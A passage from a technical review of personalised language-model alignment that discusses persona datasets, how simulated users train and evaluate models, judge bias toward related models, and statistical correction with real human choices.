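In a separate test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan compared responses from pairs of models and picked the one "more typical of values commonly held" in their country. They chose the PLURAL model over the original Llama with a probability of 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, where the difference was not statistically significant. Against a model trained on Community Alignment, which contains real people's choices, the figures were 0.62 in India and 0.52 in Brazil. The researchers had selected the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automatic scores differed most, so the differences would probably be harder to notice in ordinary use. None of the evaluators saw responses from the PersonaHub model.

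These are third-party labels, because each evaluator judged what is typical of other people. The evaluators also stated which response better matched their own values, but Agarwal and colleagues do not report those answers, arguing that the sample was too small to estimate a country's values. One Japanese evaluator wrote that Japanese society emphasises harmony, but that they personally cared more about individual expression.

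None of these results shows whether a person's survey answers help predict which of two responses that person will choose. The PRISM test in *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* doesn't show this either, because it reduced both real and invented profiles to demographic categories.

### Four meanings of diversity

A dataset can be diverse because it has many personas, the personas differ a lot, each persona has many labels, or the prompts and responses vary. Researchers often change several of these at once.

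AlignX, a dataset of 1.3 million examples, is the largest test of scale. Li, Guan and colleagues built it mainly from Reddit posts with several replies (*From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, 2025). A language model rated each reply on 90 dimensions, such as agreeableness or interest in gaming. A program then picked two contrasting replies, labelled one as preferred, searched other threads for replies with similar ratings, and combined these into the history of a single "user". People wrote most of the text, but each user is a composite of anonymous strangers. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) accordingly lists the labels as AI rankings.

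Li and colleagues trained two kinds of model on 7% of the data and on all of it. One takes the user's history as input, and the other takes a list of preferences that a language model inferred from that history.

| Test set | History, 7% | History, 100% | Inferred list, 7% | Inferred list, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignX's own users | 70.9% | 75.2% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| Simulated users with new kinds of preference | 76.5% | 63.3% | 76.6% | 81.7% |
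| Real PRISM participants | 76.7% | 68.2% | 52.4% | 55.9% |

The percentages are the share of pairs on which training moved the model towards the preferred response, not ordinary accuracy. With fourteen times as many users, the model that reads histories improved on AlignX's own test but got worse with real people. Li and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which a model learns patterns peculiar to its training data. The other model improved on all three tests but still scored much lower on PRISM. The larger dataset also contained more posts and more pairs, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of adding users. PRISM is also not an ideal test, because the researchers found that most of its pairs reflected widely shared preferences, such as for friendliness.

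The Multifaceted Collection makes it possible to examine differences between users separately from the variety of responses. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, had GPT-4 Turbo write three descriptions of what a user might value for each of about 66,000 requests, and a response to suit each description. One description for a programming question, for example, wants several solutions and assumes basic knowledge of coding. They trained Janus, a 7B model, on different parts of this material:

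| Descriptions in training | Responses in training | Fit to a user's stated values (1–5) | General helpfulness (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Generally helpful | 3.88 | 7.41 |
| One default for everyone | Generally helpful | 3.87 | 7.53 |
| None | Varied | 4.01 | 7.61 |
| Varied | Varied | 4.17 | 7.74 |

Varied responses raised the fit by 0.13 even when the model wasn't given descriptions of whom they were for. Adding the varied descriptions raised it by another 0.16. The amount of data mattered less, since a model trained on only a third of it scored 4.14. GPT-4 Turbo both wrote the data and graded the fit, and no people tested these variants. Human judges compared the full Janus model with other models, but they followed a scoring guide instead of their own tastes. Janus won or tied 75.2% of the time against Mistral 7B Instruct.

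No experiment here kept the number of personas fixed and changed only how much they differed. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) uses 50 personas chosen to differ, with half of each persona's questions written to divide them. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that user diversity determines whether a model can learn individual preferences efficiently. It assumes that users share an underlying set of features but weigh them differently. Suppose the features are brevity and warmth. If training users differ only in how much they like brevity, adding more of them won't show how tastes for warmth vary.

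PLURAL provides the clearest evidence on the effect of collecting more labels per person. Its small and full Indian datasets come from the same 100 people, and the error fell from 1.069 to 0.943 as the number of pairs per person rose from about 50 to 181. Some of that gain may come from having more prompts. In AlignX, giving a model 16 of a user's comparisons instead of two also helped, but this was only at test time and with composite users. FSPO also did better in simulation with more data per user. *Drift* (2025) uses only ten personas, with an average of 7,642 questions each.

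### Whether more personas would help

The argument for large numbers is that a new user is more likely to resemble somebody in the training data. If a share p of generated personas resembles a given person, the chance that at least one of N does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each persona independently has a 0.1% chance of resembling a given user, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with 100 personas and 73% with 1,300. Some systems rely on such resemblance. Zhang and colleagues group users into prototypes to help with new users who have given little feedback, and *Personalize Your LLM* (2025) reports that combining many users' histories worked better than adapting a model to each user alone.

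The objection also follows from the formula, because if the generator never produces a certain kind of person, p is zero, and so is the result for any N. Adding personas also doesn't correct a taste that the generator makes too common or too rare. Real survey answers set the proportions of the opinions the survey covers, but the generator's default preferences can still affect how those opinions turn into responses.

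Covering every combination of preferences isn't feasible either. AlignX has 90 dimensions, each set to positive, negative or neutral, which gives 3⁹⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴³. A model has to combine what it learned from different users, so personas that vary along the right dimensions may be more useful than a larger number of similar ones.

Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, trained an assistant that offers reminders and suggestions unprompted, then tested it with 34 people. Participants preferred the personalised version more often than simpler assistants, but the test didn't vary the number of personas, so it can't show whether 1,000 worked better than 100 would have.

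A decisive experiment would vary the number of personas and their source independently. Researchers could train models on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 personas from one generator, several generators, or real survey respondents. Every model would see the same prompts and pairs of responses. One series of runs would fix the total number of labels, and another would fix the number per persona. All the models would then predict the choices of new people.

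If resemblance matters most, accuracy should keep rising as one generator produces more personas. If shared errors dominate, accuracy should level off early, then rise again with a switch to several generators or real answers. The researchers should also report separate results for people who often disagree with the majority.

*EpiPersona* (2026) identifies Chatbot Arena and PRISM as two of the few public datasets with several choices from each identified person. The test would have to be large, because personalisation usually adds only a few percentage points. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 62% takes roughly 9,000 independent choices per model by the usual statistical standards, though fewer if every model predicts the same set of choices. Ideally, the people in the test would also answer the survey's questions. Researchers could then check how often each person chooses the response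 that PLURAL's method labels as preferred.

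## When the same kind of simulated user trains and tests a model

Researchers who train a model on simulated users usually test it on simulated users too, since real judges are as hard to recruit as real labellers. A high score in such a test means that the model has learned the simulated users' preferences, but it can be much weaker evidence that the model has learned those of real people.

### Why the score cannot reveal a shared error

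Suppose a generator wrongly assumes that Denise, the invented widow from Ohio, wants sympathy before practical information.

1. The developer trains a model on the generator's labels, so the model learns to open with sympathy for users like Denise.
2. To test the model, the developer has the same generator, or a close relative of it, play Denise and compare two answers.
3. The generator makes the same wrong assumption and picks the sympathetic answer.

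The model wins the comparison, although Denise would have preferred the list of care options and costs. A model that gave her the list would have lost. Testing on new users and new questions doesn't solve this, because the same generator still produces the judgments.

When there are only two responses to choose from, a model's agreement with the simulator limits how often it can agree with the real person. Suppose the simulator picks the same response as the person on 65% of pairs, and the trained model picks the same response as the simulator on 90%. On the other 10%, the model matches the person exactly when the simulator doesn't, so its overall agreement with the person could be anywhere from 55% to 75%.

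| Where the model departs from the simulator | Share of pairs on which the model matches the person |
|---|---|
| Only where the simulator is wrong | 65 + 10 = 75% |
| At random | 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 62% |
| Only where the simulator is right | 65 − 10 = 55% |

In general, if the model matches the simulator at rate a, and the simulator matches the person at rate s, the model matches the person at a rate between |a + s − 1| and 1 − |a − s|. The model can therefore score better on the test while matching the person less often. For example, if s is 65% and further training raises a from 90% to 100%, the model's match with the person becomes exactly 65%, which could be up to ten points higher or lower than before.

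The result depends on the kind of mistakes the simulator makes. Random mistakes tend to cancel out in training, so the model differs from the simulator mostly where the simulator was wrong. If the mistakes follow a pattern, the model learns that pattern and may differ from the simulator mainly on irregular cases, including some where the simulator correctly predicted an unusual taste.

### Who writes, labels and evaluates

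In *Same Verdict, Different Readers*, Wen, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, PERPL, to rewrite fact-checking explanations for different readers. Each simulated reader is a random combination of traits such as age, education, interests and a liking for careful deliberation. GPT-5.6 Sol writes four explanations of a verdict in different styles, and Qwen3.8-27B, playing the reader, picks one. Qwen sees the explanations in four different orders, and its choice counts only if it picks the same one at least three times.

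Wen and colleagues then look for pairs of readers who prefer opposite explanations of the same claim, and train PERPL on both labels. This prevents the model from learning to favour one kind of text for every reader, a shortcut that PERSONA's labels allow. Finally, PERPL writes new explanations, and the same Qwen model ranks them for another round of training.

*PersonaEval* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated users only for testing. Claude Haiku 4.5 simulates people who answer surveys, talk to chatbots or shop on a website, and then rates the experience.

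| System | Who writes the responses | Who labels them | Who evaluates the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSONA | GPT-4 | A fixed rule that GPT-4's tailored rewrite wins | GPT-4 |
| PersonalLLM | Eight chat models | Mixtures of ten reward models | The same mixtures |
| *FSPO* | Several models, including Llama 3.3 70B | A language model with the persona | GPT-4o, by the same procedure as the labelling; 50 real users |
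| Reward factorisation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with two traits | A language model; 28 real users |
| PERPL | GPT-5.6 Sol, then PERPL itself | Qwen3.8-27B with the profile | The same Qwen model, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash |
| PersonaEval | GPT-4o mini, in the chatbot tests | No labels, as there is no training | Claude Haiku 4.5 with the persona |

PLURAL's roles overlap too, since GPT-5 Mini wrote part of its training data and scored every answer in its automatic test.

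The row for reward factorisation describes the dataset behind the human trial. In a second experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4o role-play PRISM's 1,500 participants from their profiles and supply about 110,000 labels. They used the prompt that Dong and colleagues had tested.

Shenfeld and colleagues then compared two ways of personalising answers for these simulated participants. Answers that followed the instructions each participant had written for an ideal AI system beat unpersonalised answers 61.9% of the time, while answers fitted to ten simulated choices won 80.2% of the time. The researchers call this a clear advantage in capturing individual preferences, but a language model picked the winners. The second method was trained on simulated choices and tested by a simulated judge, whereas the instructions came from the real participants, who might have ranked the two methods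 the other way round.

### Simulated and human win rates side by side

Only two of the tabulated systems have win rates from both simulated and real users.

| System | Simulated users | Real users |
|---|---|---|
| *FSPO* | 82.6% | 68.2% |
| Reward factorisation | 83% after ten choices, 85% after twenty | 67% after fifteen |

In both cases, the advantage over an even split was about half as large with people as with simulated users. The comparisons are rough because the baselines differ. In FSPO's human study, the baseline model had instructions about length and format. In the trial by Shenfeld and colleagues, the baseline was a one-paragraph answer from GPT-4o, and volunteers could declare a tie.

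Some of the drop would occur even with a perfect simulator, because people choose inconsistently. If noise reverses one choice in eight, a true win rate of 82.6% will appear as 0.826 × 0.875 + 0.174 × 0.125, or about 74%. That would account for 8 of the 14 points that FSPO lost. FSPO's filter for position bias also removed many close comparisons from its simulated test. So we can't attribute the whole gap to circular testing, but a developer who had only the simulated figures would have greatly overestimated the win rate with real people.

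### Judges that favour their own students

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that judges answers favours models trained on its own output. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of the small model Mistral 7B on each set of answers, so each large model had its own "student". The large models then judged the students' answers against each other.

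Let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i. The bias for a pair of models is the average of two quantities, one for each student:

[WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)] / AVG(i, j), where AVG(i, j) = [WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)] / 2

If GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%, GPT-4o's rate is 10 points above the 50% average, so the bias for that student is 10/50, or 20%. The measured bias for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. If the bias were the same for both students and they were equally good, each would win about 62% of the time when its own teacher judged and 38% when the other model did.

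| How the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data | Bias |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% and 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 | 2.8% |

Between GPT-4o and Llama, however, the bias was close to zero. This could mean that neither judge favoured its own student, or that the two judges had the same preferences. The measure is zero whenever both judges give a student the same win rate, so it cannot detect errors they share.

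Style seems to explain a good part of the effect. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their students' answers, but a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their characteristic style or format, the bias between the GPT and Gemini judges fell by almost half.

The result most relevant to simulated users is the bias of only 5.2% when the generator chose between existing responses instead of writing the training answers. Labelling alone apparently causes less bias than writing does. However, Li and colleagues measured preferences for answers in general, without personas. A simulated user that trains and tests a model can also pass on mistaken beliefs about particular kinds of people, and nobody has measured that separately.

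PERPL's results fit this pattern. The table shows the share of comparisons PERPL won against three larger models, excluding ties and cases where the evaluator's choice depended on the order of the texts.

| Opponent | Qwen3.8-27B (labelled the training data) | GPT-5.6 Luna (related to the writer) | GLM-5.3 Flash (no part in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.8% | 94.9% | 54.2% |
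| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.9% | 96.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.8% | 55.1% | 57.4% |

PERPL's advantage over each of the six opponents from outside OpenAI was smallest when GLM judged, and its advantage over each of the two OpenAI models was smallest when GPT-5.6 Luna judged. Luna also favoured its own rewrites, which beat the original explanations 92% of the time when Luna judged and 71 to 74% of the time when the others did. PERPL did have more wins than losses with every evaluator, as Wen and colleagues emphasise, but the evaluator least connected to the training data often found a much smaller advantage. In most of these comparisons, GLM's choices also depended on the order of the texts more often than the others' did. Such inconsistency brings any win rate closer to 50%, so relatedness may not explain the whole difference.

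Simulated users can make a system look better even when they weren't used to train it. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* found that simulated users created an "easy mode" that raised AI agents' success rates on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The benchmark's rule-based success score was also unrelated to how good people thought the service was.

### Does a benchmark only need to rank methods correctly?

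Researchers can reply that they use simulated users to choose between methods, so inflated scores do no harm. If simulated users add 15 points to every method's win rate, the best method still comes first.

This works if the inflation is the same for every method, but a judge may inflate the scores of related models most. With Qwen as the evaluator, PERPL had a win rate of 89.8% against the original explanations, and GPT-6 Astra had 78.2%. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the evaluator, Astra had the higher win rate, at 97.0% to PERPL's 95.1%.

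PRISM-X seems to offer only limited support for the defence. Its simulated and human results for four chatbots correlated almost perfectly, but a wide gap between the better two and the worse two is enough to produce that correlation. One simulation also reversed the order of the top two, the chatbots with pooled and personalised training, which people had rated almost equally. Comparisons are usually this close because personalisation tends to add only a few points, and a change of evaluator can shift results by more than that.

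The defence is sound when the differences are large. All three evaluators preferred PERPL to the untrained model it was built from in 93 to 98% of decisive comparisons, and only a very large shared bias could reverse that result.

Developers also make many close comparisons before publishing, when they decide which parts of a method to keep. Wen and colleagues found that PERPL's final round of training raised its win rate from 82.7% to 89.8%. That round used Qwen's rankings, and Qwen was also the only judge of readers' preferences in this comparison. The rise may reflect a better fit to readers or only a better fit to Qwen.

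### Changing the judge, the profile or the people

The easiest remedy is to evaluate with a generator from another model family. This can reveal errors peculiar to the first generator, as using GLM may have done for PERPL, but not errors common to both, such as the secular and individualist leaning that Zhang and colleagues found across 21 models. PersonaEval's simulated users and chatbots come from different companies, but its human judges rated only whether each simulated user behaved consistently with its persona. Liu and colleagues themselves call for calibration against human data.

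Swapping profiles tests whether PERPL's rewrites suit a particular reader or are just better for everyone. Its rewrites for the right reader beat its rewrites for a randomly chosen other reader in 75% of decisive comparisons, averaged over the three evaluators, and beat its rewrites for the most dissimilar reader in 83%. PERPL therefore adapts to profiles in ways that simulated readers prefer.

The adaptation may still rest on stereotypes that all the models have learned. In the published examples, PERPL writes several paragraphs with caveats for readers who like to deliberate, but only the verdict and one sentence of explanation for a reader described as intuitive. Real people who score high on intuition might want the longer version when a claim concerns their health. Running the swap with real readers would show whether they do. The human trials of FSPO and reward factorisation also lacked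 this control.

Developers need held-out real users to test whether a model has improved for real people, because no simulator can show this. They must not use these users' choices to train the model or select the final version, because trying many versions on the same people will eventually fit the model to their peculiarities too. It is difficult to collect enough choices to detect a small improvement.

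### Correcting many simulated labels with a few real ones

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines a large set of simulated labels with a small set of real ones. It uses the simulated labels for a first estimate, measures the simulator's average error on cases where a real person also chose, and subtracts that error. For a win rate, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ f_j + (1/n) Σ (y_i − f_i)

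The first sum covers N comparisons judged only by a simulated user, where f_j is 1 if that user prefers the new system and 0 otherwise. The second sum covers n comparisons judged by both a real person and their simulated counterpart. Here y_i is the person's choice and f_i is the counterpart's, both coded in the same way.

In an invented example, simulated users prefer the new system in 80% of 10,000 comparisons. In another 400 comparisons, real people and their simulated counterparts judge the same answers. The simulated users prefer the new system in 316 of these (79%) and the people in 264 (66%). The simulated users overstate the win rate by 13 points, so the corrected win rate is 80 − 13 = 67%.

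This estimate is close to the 66% from the people alone, as it should be. Simulated labels are useful here only if they make the estimate more precise. Its variance is approximately

Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n

The first term is tiny because N is large. The second depends on how often the simulated users and the people make the same choice.

| Data used | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 400 real choices only | ±4.6 points |
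| With simulated choices that match 75% of the real ones | ±4.8 points |
| With simulated choices that match 85% of the real ones | ±3.7 points |

At 85% agreement, the 400 real choices are worth about 640. At 75%, adding 10,000 simulated choices makes the estimate slightly worse than ignoring them. A refinement of the method multiplies every simulated choice by a weight between 0 and 1. The best weight here, about 0.46, gives a small gain at 75% agreement, reducing the margin to ±4.3 points.

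These figures matter because 75% agreement is realistic. PRISM participants' ratings matched their own rankings on only about 78% of pairs, and GPT-4 matched about 73% of their choices. A developer using current simulated users to predict which chatbot response a person will prefer would probably still need almost as many real participants.

If the 400 comparisons are a random sample of the users and questions of interest, the method corrects the average regardless of the simulator's errors, including any that the trained model has learned. The margins of error are wider if several comparisons come from the same person. The correction cannot repair the training data, and the average can be accurate while the estimate for a minority is wrong. If the simulator overestimates satisfaction by 5 points for most users and by 40 points for those who want blunt answers, a single overall correction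 will still overstate how well the system serves the second group. Estimating that properly requires real choices from people who like blunt answers.
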